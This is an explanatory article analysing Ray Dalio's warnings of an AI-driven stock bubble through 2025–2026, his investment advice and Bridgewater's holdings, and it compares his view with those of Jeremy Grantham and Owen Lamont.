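Dalio treats the 1929 crash and the Great Depression as one sequence. Many economic historians give more weight to the waves of bank failures that began a year after the crash, and no recession followed the crash of 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. Dalio concedes that 1927 to 1933 is one of the more extreme cases. He sees the same process in Japan in 1989 and 1990, in the dotcom bust of 2000, and in 1971, when President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. But the 1971 crisis was mainly a run on the dollar by its foreign holders, not a collapse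 in share prices. A theory that covers all of these cases is hard to refute, because some investors always need cash when prices are falling.

### What could make investors sell

Dalio has named four triggers.

| Trigger | How it works | When he named it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter monetary policy | Loans cost more and are harder to renew | October 2025 |
| Debt repayments | Borrowers sell shares to repay lenders | November 2025 |
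| Wealth taxes | Owners sell shares to pay tax on gains they have not turned into cash | November 2025 |
| Heavy stock issuance | New shares compete with existing ones for investors' cash | August 2026 |

He regards tighter monetary policy as the classic trigger. In October 2025, he thought the Federal Reserve was much more likely to ease policy than tighten it, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Fed had cut its interest rate to between 4% and 4.25% the month before. In November he again told CNBC that policy would not tighten for now, Pringle reported. Under his theory, he therefore had reason to expect no immediate crash, and there was none.

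By August 2026, Dalio was naming rising interest rates and stock issuance as the two main forces. He did so in the podcast that Lichtenberg covered two months after SpaceX went public in the largest listing ever. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he said. Issuance uses up cash that people might otherwise have spent on existing shares, though it doesn't force anyone to sell. The essay allows for this, since it says that a bubble bursts when the money flowing into an asset begins to dry up.

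Wealth taxes get the most space in the essay. The United States has never had one, but California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Dalio put the total wealth of American households at about $150 trillion, of which less than $5 trillion was cash or deposits. He calculated that a national tax of 1% to 2% a year would require more than $1 trillion to $2 trillion in cash each year, and he expected that raising that much cash would burst the bubble. On the full $150 trillion, the tax would come to $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion. His lower figures fit a tax on the richest tenth of households, who own about two thirds of the total.

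Dalio told the December podcast that American wealth was about eight and a half times the amount of money. If wealth is $150 trillion, that ratio implies nearly $18 trillion of money, far more than the $5 trillion in the essay's tax example. He must be using a narrower definition of money in the example, which makes the tax look much harder to pay. A bill of $1 trillion to $2 trillion would take 20% to 40% of $5 trillion, but only 6% to 11% of $18 trillion.

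The government would also spend what it collected, so the money would end up in other people's bank accounts. Share prices could still fall, because the recipients would probably buy fewer shares than the taxpayers had sold. The podcast's host, Nikhil Kamath, asked whether governments could take the tax in shares instead, which would avoid the sales. Dalio thought this was unrealistic because governments need money to spend.

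Dalio also objected that a wealth tax would drive rich people away, is hard to administer, and takes money from productive investments. He would prefer a tax of perhaps 5% to 10% on gains that owners have not yet cashed in, but this would also require cash from people who have sold nothing. If $100 of shares rose to $115, the tax on the gain would be $0.75 to $1.50, compared with $1.15 to $2.30 for a wealth tax of 1% to 2%. For market stability, the main advantage of taxing gains is that owners would owe nothing after a year in which their shares fell.

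### Why higher interest rates hurt distant profits most

Interest rates also affect share prices directly, by changing the present value of future profits. The present value of a profit is the profit divided by (1 + r)^n, where r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years until the profit is earned. The table shows how present value changes when the rate rises from 4% to 5%.

| $100 of profit due in | Present value at 4% | Present value at 5% | Change |
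|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $96.15 | $95.24 | −1% |
| 10 years | $67.56 | $61.39 | −9% |
| 20 years | $45.64 | $37.69 | −17% |
| 30 years | $30.83 | $23.14 | −25% |

Rising interest rates only slightly reduce the value of a company that will earn most of its profits soon. They reduce it much more if that value depends on what AI may earn in the 2040s and 2050s, even if profit forecasts haven't changed. In practice the effect can be weaker, because rates often rise when the economy is strong and investors expect higher profits.

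This effect doesn't depend on anyone needing cash, because investors with no debts or taxes to pay will still offer less for a distant profit when a safe bond pays more. Lichtenberg reported that Dalio made a similar point on Bloomberg Television in June 2026, saying that rising long-term rates were shrinking the extra return stocks have usually offered over bonds. In his January post, Dalio had already estimated that the expected return on stocks was slightly below that on bonds.

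### The Financial Times interview of January 2025

Ten months before the essay, Dalio told the Financial Times that high valuations and the risk of higher interest rates could together "prick the bubble". The Federal Reserve had signalled in December 2024 that it would cut rates less in 2025 than investors had hoped, as Benzinga noted. High prices made the risk worse because shares that depend on distant profits have the most to lose from higher rates, as the table shows.

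Dalio's comparison with 1998 and 1999 covers a wide range of market levels, since the Nasdaq composite more than tripled between the start of 1998 and its peak in March 2000. Even so, investors who bought at the start of 1998 and held had lost money by the autumn of 2002. The comparison is a better guide to the eventual outcome than to the next year. The interest rate risk did not materialise in 2025, when the Federal Reserve cut rates and US shares rose.

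Dalio also made a point in the interview that does not depend on timing. He expected AI to change the world and succeed as a technology, but said that "some people are confusing that with the investments being successful", as quoted in *Wall St's AI bubble resembles run-up to dotcom crash*. Suppose a share costs $100 and the company earns $1 per share, a P/E of 100. Over ten years the technology does everything its supporters hoped, and profit quadruples to $4 per share. If investors then pay a more ordinary 20 times profit, the share is worth $80. An investor who bought at $100 has lost a fifth of her money, apart from any dividends, even though she was right about the technology.

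Competition can have the same result. In the June 2026 interview, Dalio said that a company in a technology race must either spend heavily, without worrying whether it is spending too much, or lose its share of the market, according to Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026). If all the competitors spend heavily, customers may get cheap, excellent AI while shareholders earn little.

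### The ratio of wealth to money

Dalio said on the December podcast that stock market wealth was about three times the amount of money, roughly the same ratio as in 1929 and 2000. Business Today's *'Watch out for a burst'* (2025) describes a chart in the November essay in which the ratio was above four, higher than at either of those peaks. Share prices did not fall by a quarter in the month between the two, so he was either rounding loosely or using a different measure. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession* applies the comparison with 1929 and 2000 to the ratio of 8.5 for all wealth, but in the transcript it follows the figure for stocks.

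Two more charts in the essay compare the ratio with stock returns over the following ten years. When stock wealth was unusually large relative to money, returns over the next decade tended to be poor. Business Today reads the charts as implying that, from the latest level, stocks would return a low to middle single-digit percentage before inflation, and roughly zero or slightly less after it. The 4.7% a year that Dalio expected in January is within the pre-inflation range.

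The charts are reasonable evidence that stocks were expensive, but they do not test the theory about cash. The ratio goes up whenever share prices rise faster than the amount of money, so it is partly another measure of price. High prices tend to lead to low returns whether or not anyone has to sell, and P/E ratios, which don't involve the amount of money, show a similar pattern. The ratio can also mislead when the central bank creates a lot of money, because it then falls even if shares are no cheaper relative to profits.

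### Why he thinks a bust would be politically dangerous

The essay compares the richest 10% of American households with the poorest 60%, whom Dalio chose because they are the majority.

| Share of the US total | Richest 10% | Poorest 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Income | about 50% | about 30% |
| Wealth | about two thirds | 5% |
| Stocks | about 90% | about 5% |
| Federal taxes | about two thirds of income tax | less than 5% |

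The wealth gap had widened quickly. From 2020 to 2025, the wealth of the poorest half of Americans grew by a little over $2 trillion, while that of the richest 0.1% grew by about $10 trillion, to $22.33 trillion, according to Federal Reserve data cited by Fortune (2025). Dalio expects AI to widen the gap further by raising the value of shares that the rich own and replacing some of the work other people do for a living.

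Dalio sees one danger during the boom, when most of the gains of the rich go untaxed because the United States taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells. Voters who have had no part in the boom will want to tax that wealth, and the tax could end the boom by forcing the rich to sell shares. He sees another danger after a bust, when the economy shrinks and the government needs money just as people are angriest about who has it. In the 1930s, American voters replaced President Hoover with Roosevelt, who raised the top income tax rate to 79%, from 25% in the 1920s, and greatly increased taxes on estates and gifts.

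Dalio thinks indebted democracies can now do little to respond. They struggle to find buyers for more debt, the rich can leave or stop funding politicians who tax them, and spending cuts would fall mostly on the poorer 60%. In June 2026 he said the period between that year's midterm elections and the 2028 presidential election would be especially risky.

Concentrated ownership also has a stabilising effect, which Dalio gives less attention. Rich households can usually pay their bills without selling shares in a bad month, and families that own almost no stock lose almost nothing directly when prices fall, though they suffer through lost jobs and lower wages. The richest tenth account for about half of consumer spending, so if they cut theirs by 5%, the total falls by about 2.5%. That is enough for many people who gained little from the boom to lose their jobs. For these reasons, the political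 part of his argument is more convincing than the claim that concentration makes a wave of selling more likely.

### Every sale has a buyer

Dalio often writes as if a market were in danger because there is too little money to cash out all the wealth. But selling does not use up money. When one investor sells $1 million of shares, another pays $1 million, which the seller can spend or reinvest. The same dollars can settle any number of trades. An 8.5-to-1 ratio of wealth to money would matter directly only if everyone wanted cash at once and kept it. Owners of houses and shares have never been able to all cash out at the same time.

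When shareholders sell to raise cash, how far the price falls depends on how much buyers think the shares are worth and whether they have the money to buy them. Suppose shareholders need to raise $100 million, and the shares trade at $100. If pension funds or foreign investors are willing to buy at $98, the sellers part with about 1.02 million shares and the price falls only 2%. If nobody will pay more than $50, they have to sell 2 million shares, and the quoted value of every other owner's holdings is cut in half.

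Dalio's theory is strongest when the likely buyers are short of cash at the same time as the sellers. If banks stop lending, the investors who know an industry best may have their own debts to repay, and the shares go to outsiders who want a large discount. Economists call this a fire sale. Borrowing is therefore a better warning sign than the ratio of wealth to money. When Dalio wrote the essay, investors owed a record $1.2 trillion on loans against their shares, though a record in dollars is expected when share prices are also near a record.

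### Can disappointing profits burst a bubble?

Dalio expects bubbles to burst when investors need cash, whereas the common view is that they burst when investors realise that profits will fall short. "Bubbles don't burst because people wake up one morning" and decide that profits will be too low, he wrote in a passage quoted by The Wealth Advisor. He argues that it takes years, sometimes decades, to find out whether an investment has earned enough. He accepts that profits affect the final return, but not that they are the main cause of the bust.

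Investors can lower their forecasts before the final result is known, though, and Dalio's own startup example shows how little selling it then takes to lower a valuation. If selling a 5% stake for $50 million can create a valuation of $1 billion, a later sale of the same stake for $25 million reduces it to $500 million. This can happen because new buyers are less hopeful, even if nobody is short of cash.

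This happened to Nvidia on the day the Financial Times interview appeared, when DeepSeek's cheap model made investors doubt that AI developers would need so many chips. In the last week of July 2026, Meta's shares fell by nearly 10% and Alphabet's by 4% despite strong profits, while Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, as investors judged which companies' spending would pay off. Both episodes involved individual companies over a few days, and Dalio could fairly reply that neither was the end of a bubble. But he gave a similar example in June, when he said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports would make all AI stocks crash. A blockade would first damage the companies' expected profits.

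The dotcom bust partly fits both explanations. In line with Dalio's theory, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, and the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, before the last two increases. Companies had also been selling many new shares, which fits his theory too. But many internet firms had no profits and depended on money from investors, so they ran out of cash after investors lost faith in their future profits.

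The rest of the decline is harder for Dalio to explain. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which should have relieved a shortage of cash, but the Nasdaq kept falling until October 2002 and lost nearly four fifths of its value in all. Lower profit expectations more naturally explain a slide that lasted two and a half years. The 2001 recession was mild, whereas investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares before the 1929 crash, which led into the Depression. Forced selling may therefore affect how much damage a bust causes more than whether one begins.

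## What Dalio advised investors to do

Dalio told CNBC in November 2025 that investors should not sell just because there was a bubble, although he expected "very low returns" over the next ten years, as Pringle reported. In his view, a bubble bursts only when investors need cash, so prices can keep rising until something makes them need it. Low expected returns are a reason to own fewer shares, but investors can't use them to time a sale, because a poor decade could begin with a crash next month, include one in year six, or pass without one while prices stay flat.

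Dalio mostly advised investors on how to divide their savings among different investments, and his advice changed little as prices moved. Real Investment Advice's *Ray Dalio Says Sell* adds "But Not Yet" to its title, as if he would later say when to sell. His advice is also hard to prove wrong, because "it's a bubble, but don't sell" fits both a rise and a fall in prices. The return estimates he gave in January 2026 are easier to check.

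### Almost no extra return for owning stocks

In his January post, Dalio estimated that US stocks would return about 4.7% a year over the long term and bonds about 4.9%. Investors normally expect stocks to return more than bonds because stocks can lose half their value in a year or two. On Dalio's figures, this extra return, called the equity risk premium, was slightly below zero. He ranked his stock estimate in the lowest tenth of its historical range.

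The table shows what $100 would become in ten years. The last column assumes 3% inflation, which *There's still no substitute for 10-15% gold allocation in investor portfolios* (Hoffman, 2026) reports is the rate Dalio tells savers to plan for. For comparison, the last row assumes stocks return four percentage points more than bonds.

| Yearly return | $100 after ten years | In today's buying power |
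|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (stocks, Dalio's estimate) | $158 | $118 |
| 4.9% (bonds, Dalio's estimate) | $161 | $120 |
| 8.9% (stocks with a four-point premium) | $235 | $175 |

The missing premium matters much more than the $3 difference between stocks and bonds, because a stock investor would take all the usual risk and end up with about $77 less than in the last row. Even so, $118 is a slightly better result than the near-zero or negative return after inflation that Business Today took from his November essay.

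Dalio did not say which bonds he meant. Morningstar took them to be long-term government bonds, which fits, because ten-year US government bonds yielded only a little over 4% at the time, about half a point less than stocks offered.

His estimate for stocks also assumes normal growth in productivity and profits, which AI optimists dispute, so they could accept Dalio's method and still reject his conclusion. If AI added two percentage points a year to profit growth and the P/E stayed the same, stocks would return 6.7% a year and $100 would become $191.

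### The cost of selling early

Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech of 5 December 1996 is a good test of what selling early costs. Suppose one investor kept $100 in the S&P 500 from that day, while another sold and earned 6% a year, compounded, which was roughly the yield on ten-year government bonds at the time.

| Date | S&P 500 | $100 left in the index, before dividends | $100 at 6% |
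|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | 744 | $100 | $100 |
| 24 March 2000 (peak) | 1,527 | $205 | $121 |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 777 | $104 | $141 |
| 5 December 2006 | 1,415 | $190 | $179 |

The seller missed a doubling and was not clearly ahead until more than five years later. Even then, she had to buy back near the low to benefit fully. By the end of the decade, the investor who had not sold was ahead again, and with dividends reinvested had more than $220.

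Selling two years later, at the end of 1998, worked out very differently. The seller was still early, because the S&P 500 rose another 24% from its year-end level of 1,229 before it peaked. But two crashes over the next ten years reduced $100 left in the index to about $87, even with dividends. The same $100 in bonds, which yielded nearly 4.7% at the end of 1998, would have grown to about $158.

This is awkward for Dalio, who in January 2025 compared the market to 1998 and 1999. If he was right, selling might have paid off over ten years, although the seller would have missed gains at first. An investor who sells only some of their stocks doesn't need to know whether the year is more like 1996 or 1998, because they give up only part of the gain in the first case and avoid part of the loss in the second.

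### Why he also disliked long-term bonds

Dalio rejected choosing bonds over stocks, despite an expected return of 4.9% on bonds and 4.7% on stocks, because a bond pays a fixed number of dollars and he expected those dollars to buy less. He wrote that borrowers would have to refinance nearly $10 trillion of debt while foreign demand for US bonds was weakening. He also expected the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates, which would leave savers with less after inflation.

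When yields rise, long-term bonds lose the most value, just as distant profits do. If yields on new bonds rise from 4.9% to 5.9% a year, an existing bond that pays 4.9% loses about 2% of its price if it has two years left, 7% if it has ten, and 14% if it has thirty.

The yield on the ten-year US government bond had risen to about 5.06% by 2 December 2026, according to Kitco NewsWire's *Gold gains $54, silver jumps over 3% despite rising yields* (2026). By then, a new ten-year bond bought in early January had lost roughly 6% of its price, more than it had paid in interest.

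Dalio was right to avoid these bonds, but he misjudged the Federal Reserve, which raised rates in 2026. He also thought the gap between long-term and short-term yields would probably widen, but the gap between ten-year and two-year yields shrank from about 0.7 percentage points at the start of the year to about 0.25.

On 6 October he told the Greenwich Economic Forum that he was "short" bonds, meaning he was betting his own money that their prices would fall, according to 金融界's *达利欧警告未来两年或现债务危机* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected a debt crisis within the next two years because there would be too many bonds and too few buyers.

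### Gold, foreign stocks and spreading risk

Dalio wrote in January that he did not want to be his readers' investment adviser, though he thought they could guess which positions he liked. Morningstar guessed that he liked gold and assets outside the United States as protection against a falling dollar. But Dalio also wrote that stocks and gold were "no longer cheap" after their gains in 2025.

He has been more specific about gold elsewhere. Rogelberg (2026) recalled in *Ray Dalio warns the world is 'on the brink'* that Dalio had earlier recommended putting 15% of a portfolio in gold. In October 2026 he recommended 5% to 15%, and in November 10% to 15%, whether the investor expected good times or bad. He values gold because it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise to pay, so it can hold its value when borrowers and governments are in trouble.

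A holding of that size reduces losses in a crash but cannot prevent large ones. Suppose 85% of a portfolio is in stocks and 15% in gold, and stocks fall by half. The portfolio loses 42.5% if the price of gold doesn't change, and 35% if gold rises by 50%.

Dalio therefore relies more on owning many different investments. In November 2026, he told savers that before taking risks, they should work out how much their families need and check that they would still have it after inflation and a 50% loss. A family that needs $200,000 should start with at least $400,000, plus an allowance for inflation. He then recommends owning 10 to 15 good investments that do not move together, which he says cuts risk to about a fifth without lowering the return.

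The principle is sound, but the figure is too high. If an investor splits money equally among investments that are equally risky and completely unrelated, the size of the portfolio's swings is that of a single investment divided by the square root of the number held. Ten investments reduce the swings to about 32% of their original size, and fifteen reduce them to about 26%. It takes 25 investments to reduce them to a fifth.

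Unrelated investments are also hard to find. Correlation measures how closely two investments move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. If the average correlation among fifteen investments is 0.3, the portfolio's swings are still 59% as large as those of a single investment. Correlations often rise in a crisis, when investors sell whatever they can.

### How the alternatives did in 2026

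From the start of 2026 to about 8 April, a gold fund gained 9.6% and a fund of emerging-market shares outside China gained 16.7%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.9%, according to PortfoliosLab. Gold reached a record in January, but on 3 February Dalio said it was about 16% below its high. He thought people were wrong to decide whether to own gold by asking if its price would go up or down.

Most of gold's fall came later. *Ray Dalio Keeps Telling Investors to Hold Gold* (Liverance, 2026) reports that by mid-November gold was at a one-year low, 28% below its January record. The table compares prices at the end of 2025 with the latest ones. The gold price for 4 December comes from *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7* (Hoffman, 2026). The other recent prices, from late November, appear alongside finanzen.net's *Ray Dalios Bridgewater mischt kräftig um*.

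| | End of 2025 (approx.) | Late 2026 | Change | Change for a dollar investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, per ounce | $4,330 | $3,720 | −14% | −14% |
| Euro Stoxx 50 (large euro-area companies) | 5,790 | 6,089 | +5% | −2% |
| DAX (large German companies) | 24,490 | 25,441 | +4% | −3% |
| One euro | $1.17 | $1.09 | −7% | −7% |

Dividends would add about three percentage points to the Euro Stoxx 50's return, while the DAX already includes them. An American who bought euro-area shares in January had therefore roughly broken even by late November. The shares rose in euros, but the dollar's recovery cancelled the gain, the reverse of what had happened in 2025. The S&P 500 fell sharply in November but was still close to its level in the week of Dalio's post. Europe is only part of the foreign market, and emerging-market shares may have kept more of their early lead.

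Hoffman (2026) reported in *Gold's 'disappointing year' prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast to $4,250/oz* that Joni Teves, a strategist at UBS, blamed gold's weakness partly on higher inflation-adjusted interest rates. Gold pays no interest, so investors give up more income by holding it when bonds pay 5%. She also mentioned the strong dollar and investors who sold gold to cover losses elsewhere.

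That last cause matters most for Dalio's advice. Christensen (2026) reports in *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* that November was gold's worst month since 2016, and that one analyst thought investors had sold it to cover stock losses as they worried about AI spending. Gold thus failed to protect investors in the kind of sell-off that people who fear an AI bubble worry about. Dalio's own theory suggests this happened because investors who need cash will sell gold as well as shares.

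One bad month doesn't show whether gold would help in a longer crisis. In 2008 gold fell by about 30% between March and November, then recovered and ended the year slightly higher, while stocks lost more than a third. The 2026 loss was also manageable at the size Dalio recommended, since a 14% fall in gold lowers the value of a portfolio with 15% in gold by about 2%. Someone who had bought gold at the end of 2024, before his first warning, was still about 40% ahead.

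### Bridgewater's AI holdings and Dalio's own money

News reports often treat Bridgewater's trades as Dalio's. In February 2026, Deep News' *Critical Alert* presented his views together with "portfolio adjustments" from the firm's latest filing, as though he had made them. He had given up control of the firm in 2022, according to Hedgeweek, and he no longer owned any of it by the time of those trades. He said he would remain a client, a mentor and an investor in its funds, according to Oninvest's *'A perfect ending'*.

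US regulators require large investment managers to list their American shares every quarter in a form called a 13F. Bridgewater's forms include large stakes in AI companies. The Nvidia figures below come from HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Bridgewater Associates, LP's holdings in NVIDIA CORP* and the site's later *Bridgewater Associates, LP* pages, except those for September 2026, which come from *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Keeps 16% of Its $23 Billion Stock Portfolio* (Beren, 2026).

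| End of | Nvidia shares | Value | Share of the listed portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7.2 million | $1.1 billion | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | 2.5 million | $468 million | 1.8% |
| December 2025 | 3.9 million | $721 million | 2.6% |
| March 2026 | 4.7 million | $819 million | 3.7% |
| June 2026 | 3.9 million | $774 million | 3.2% |
| September 2026 | 2.7 million | $614 million | 2.7% |

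Bridgewater increased its Nvidia holding by 54% in the quarter when Dalio told CNBC that markets were in a bubble, and bought more in the quarter of his January post. It then sold Nvidia shares and, between March and June 2026, nearly halved its $914 million stake in Amazon. In the next quarter it cut Amazon and Alphabet but bought more of the chipmakers Qualcomm and Micron, according to *桥水三季度转向AI硬件与能源* (杨, 2026). These trades look more like moving money among AI companies than abandoning them.

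These trades would be weak evidence of Dalio's opinion even if he still ran the firm. A 13F omits short positions and most bonds, currencies and commodities. Bridgewater could own $614 million of Nvidia and short the same amount of other chipmakers' stock, and it would then profit even if Nvidia fell, as long as the others fell more. The September filing lists 974 positions worth $23 billion, while the firm managed about $92 billion in mid-2025. The Nvidia stake also fell by nearly two thirds in one quarter and rose by half in the next, so readers can infer little about any long-term view from a single filing.

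Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's current co-chief investment officer, wrote that easier monetary policy and new technology "could lead to bubble dynamics", with large falls in share prices along the way, according to the firm. Jensen's view of AI is close to Dalio's, though he described a bubble as something that might develop rather than one already in its early stages.

Dalio's own investments are a better guide to his interests, but outsiders can see very little of them. Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio Embraces Family Office Life as CIO* (2025) reported that he had taken charge of investing at his family office, the private firm that manages his fortune. Bloomberg's *Ray Dalio's Family Office Reveals $500 Million Bet on US Stocks* (2026) reported that the office listed about $503 million of US stock investments at the end of 2025, more than three quarters of it in a single exchange-traded fund. That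 is about 3% of his wealth, which Forbes estimated at $15.4 billion.

Dalio has a financial interest in some of his warnings. His bet against bonds makes money if their prices fall, and the January post recommended his book on debt crises and an investment course that carries his name. These interests don't make his estimates wrong, and he disclosed the bond bet himself.

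## The view that US stocks were already in an extreme bubble

Three weeks after Dalio described a bubble in its early stages, Jeremy Grantham wrote that US stocks had been in one for a long time. Grantham, who co-founded the Boston investment firm GMO, is known for warning about Japanese shares and property in the 1980s, internet stocks in the 1990s and American housing in 2007. His *Valuing AI* (2026), whose second half is by the financial historian Edward Chancellor, appeared on 28 January.

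### A price two standard deviations above its trend

GMO calls any asset a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. The standard deviation measures how far the price usually strays from that trend. For example, if the trend puts a stock index at 100 today and the standard deviation is 20, the index is in a bubble above 140. If prices strayed from their trend in a bell curve, they would be that high about 2.3% of the time, or roughly one year in 44. Real markets are less regular, and an expensive market often stays expensive for years.

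A fall from 140 to 100 is a loss of 29%. But if the trend grows by 2% a year and the index takes five years to fall back to it, the index ends at about 110, a loss of 21%. The rule therefore gives a rough idea of how much investors could lose, but not when they would lose it.

GMO studied more than 300 such bubbles in all kinds of assets, but Grantham does not say how many returned to their trend. He acknowledges "a few genuine paradigm shifts", such as oil after 1970 and the stock markets of developing countries like India as their economies became more capitalist. He writes that in large developed stock markets, prices had always fallen all the way back to trend. His American examples are the stock market in 1929, 1972 and 2000, and housing in 2006, which reached three standard deviations above trend.

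The US stock market's peak of December 2021 is the one unfinished case. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022 and the Magnificent Seven fell almost 50%, but Grantham thinks the release of ChatGPT stopped the fall before prices reached their trend. He calls the result a "bubble within a bubble" and rates the chance that the AI bubble never bursts as "slim to none", according to *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

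Grantham names only three cases from the US stock market, so his "always" is weaker evidence than 300 cases would suggest. Greenwood and colleagues found that only about half of the industries whose shares had doubled went on to crash. Both findings could be right, because Greenwood and colleagues looked at fast rises in single industries, while Grantham looks at how far a whole market is from its trend.

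### Why a great technology can be a bad investment

Grantham thinks AI may be as important as the railways were, and he expects a bubble for that reason. When everyone can see that a technology matters, investors put too much money into it and competition drives down their profits.

Chancellor's main example is the British railway boom of the 1840s. Investment in railways peaked at around 7% of national income, and by the end of the boom there were three lines between London and Peterborough. Railway shares lost more than 65% in the second half of the decade, but the railways themselves remained. Shares in companies that eventually succeed can also collapse. Amazon's fell by over 90% in the dotcom crash, long before the company was worth more than $2 trillion.

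Grantham compares AI with the minicomputers that investment firms bought in the 1970s and 1980s. The first buyers had an advantage for two or three years, until their rivals had them too. He expects AI to change how people work but to leave total company profits about where they would have been without it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Blood in the streets’*.

He also argues that investors count good times twice, by paying a high P/E for profits that are already unusually high. Suppose a company normally earns $5 a share and investors pay 15 times that, or $75. In a boom it earns $7 and they pay 25 times that, or $175. When profits and the P/E return to normal, profits fall by 29% but the share price falls by 57%.

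GMO (2026) found some support for this view in March. Since 1985, the S&P 500 has tended to do worse after its non-financial companies invested heavily, although there have been few large investment booms in that time. Chancellor's "hunch" in January that the AI investment boom might be close to its end has held up less well. By May, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, about 2% of US economic output, compared with 1.6% in the projection he had cited.

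### How prices compared with earlier peaks

In August 2026, Lichtenberg reported that, according to Grantham and Chancellor's paper, US stocks had been more expensive on two measures only in 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021. The first measure, the price-to-book ratio, compares companies' market value with the net assets in their accounts. The second, the cyclically adjusted P/E (CAPE), divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, so that one unusually good or bad year has little effect.

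The paper contains no such finding, and its figures contradict the claim. Chancellor gives a CAPE of 40 for January 2026, above the levels of 1929 (32.6) and 2021 (38.6) and below only the 2000 peak (43.5). Ben Inker, Grantham's colleague at GMO, wrote in a letter republished by Advisor Perspectives that price-to-book was at a record in November 2025. He also noted that the market as a whole was cheaper in 1972 than in the mid-1960s.

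Lichtenberg had attributed the same claim in April to Grantham, who may just have been listing great market peaks. In an interview in Morningstar's *How to Spot a Market Bubble*, Grantham named most of the same years as the most euphoric in the market's history.

The correct comparison is more worrying than the misreported one. The average CAPE since 1880 is 17.6, and a fall from 40 to that level would cut share prices by 56% if average earnings stayed the same. GMO has used this kind of reasoning successfully before. In January 2000 it assumed that valuations and profit margins would return to normal. On that basis it forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade, and the index lost 3.5% a year.

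### Can the trend change, and how long should investors wait?

The result of Grantham's method depends on where he draws the trend line. Suppose an index stood at 100 fifty years ago and stands at 400 today, after inflation. If the trend grows by 2% a year from 100, it has reached 269 and the index is 49% above it. If it grows by 2.5%, it has reached 344 and the index is 16% above it. With a standard deviation of 20%, only the first trend line indicates a bubble.

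A trend can also shift permanently, as Grantham accepts for oil and India. Higher US stock prices than in the past might be justified if companies can keep their profit margins high or interest rates stay lower. GMO has allowed for lower rates since the mid-2010s by averaging forecasts for several long-run levels of interest rates. Inker wrote that GMO's older assumptions would have made its 2021 forecasts even gloomier.

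Grantham and Chancellor reply that people have talked of a new era in every great bubble. That history is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot show that the trend is unchanged this time. More than four years after the 2021 peak, Grantham still treated that bubble as unfinished. A critic could instead call it the first permanent shift in a large developed market, and Grantham's definition sets no time limit that would settle the disagreement.

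Waiting for the bubble to burst has been expensive for anyone who sold. On 5 January 2021, five years to the day before Dalio's post, Grantham warned of an epic bubble in a letter called "Waiting for the Last Dance". The S&P 500 stood at 3,727 that day. It rose 29% over the next year, and at its low in October 2022 it was only 4% below its level on the day of the letter. By the end of the week of Dalio's post, it was 87% above that level. Someone who sold on the day of the letter could have bought back at a lower price only for short periods in 2022.

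The investment firm GQG once had more than 70% of its portfolios in technology and related stocks. It began moving out of AI stocks in late 2024, and its returns suffered, according to Morningstar's *GQG*. The firm still thinks it is right, and argues that strong chip orders are not evidence against a bubble because bubbles often begin with real demand.

GMO can answer that it stayed invested rather than selling everything. Its most flexible portfolio lost 14% after inflation between December 2021 and September 2022, while a mix of 60% global shares and 40% US bonds lost 26%. By November 2025, GMO's portfolio had returned 14 percentage points more than that mix since the 2021 peak, but the S&P 500 had done better than either.

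### Lamont's four tests

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for bubbles mainly in how investors and companies behave. He knows from experience that high prices are a poor guide to timing. He told Fortune (2026) that he produced research in 1996 arguing that the market was overvalued, and that the S&P 500 then doubled.

Lamont defines a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads to speculative trading in an obviously overvalued asset. *We are Not in an AI Bubble* contains his four tests, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse", and his verdict for December 2025. The last column shows his view in November 2026.

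| Test | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are unreasonably high | Plausibly met | Stronger case, but "not absurdly overvalued" |
| Unusually many investors think prices are too high but expect them to rise | Met | Met |
| Companies sell unusually large amounts of stock | Not met | Met, with reservations |
| Unusually many new investors are buying | Met | Met |

The second test is coherent because investors can rationally buy a share they consider overpriced if they believe someone else will soon pay more for it. Lamont saw this belief emerge in late 2024. In an October 2025 survey by the broker Charles Schwab, 67% of individual investors called the market overvalued. For the fourth test, Lamont cited increased trading by American individuals and purchases by foreigners, which came to about 1% of all US shares in a year.

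Lamont gives the third test extra weight because he regards companies as the "smart money". Their executives know the business best and tend to sell new shares when the price is too high and buy shares back when it is low. In 2000, companies' sales of stock over the previous year exceeded their buybacks by more than 5% of the market's value. In November 2025, buybacks exceeded sales by 0.9%. Lamont's answer was a "firm no" on issuance and a "weak yes" on price, so he concluded that there was no bubble yet and was less worried than Dalio.

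The price test was a weak yes because Lamont estimated that stocks still offered expected returns 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher than bonds. Dalio's estimate of this gap, made at almost the same time, was slightly below zero, while the finance professor Aswath Damodaran put it at 4 to 6 points. Because these estimates differ so much, the result of the price test depends heavily on whose forecast is used.

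Lamont has moved steadily toward calling the market a bubble. His answer was "not even close" in March 2024 and "getting close" that July (Lamont, 2024, *Getting bubbly*). In June 2026 he was alarmed by wild swings in chip stocks and by analysts' profit forecasts, but he still did not say whether the market was in a bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*). By 18 November he saw a 70% chance that it was already in an AI bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*).

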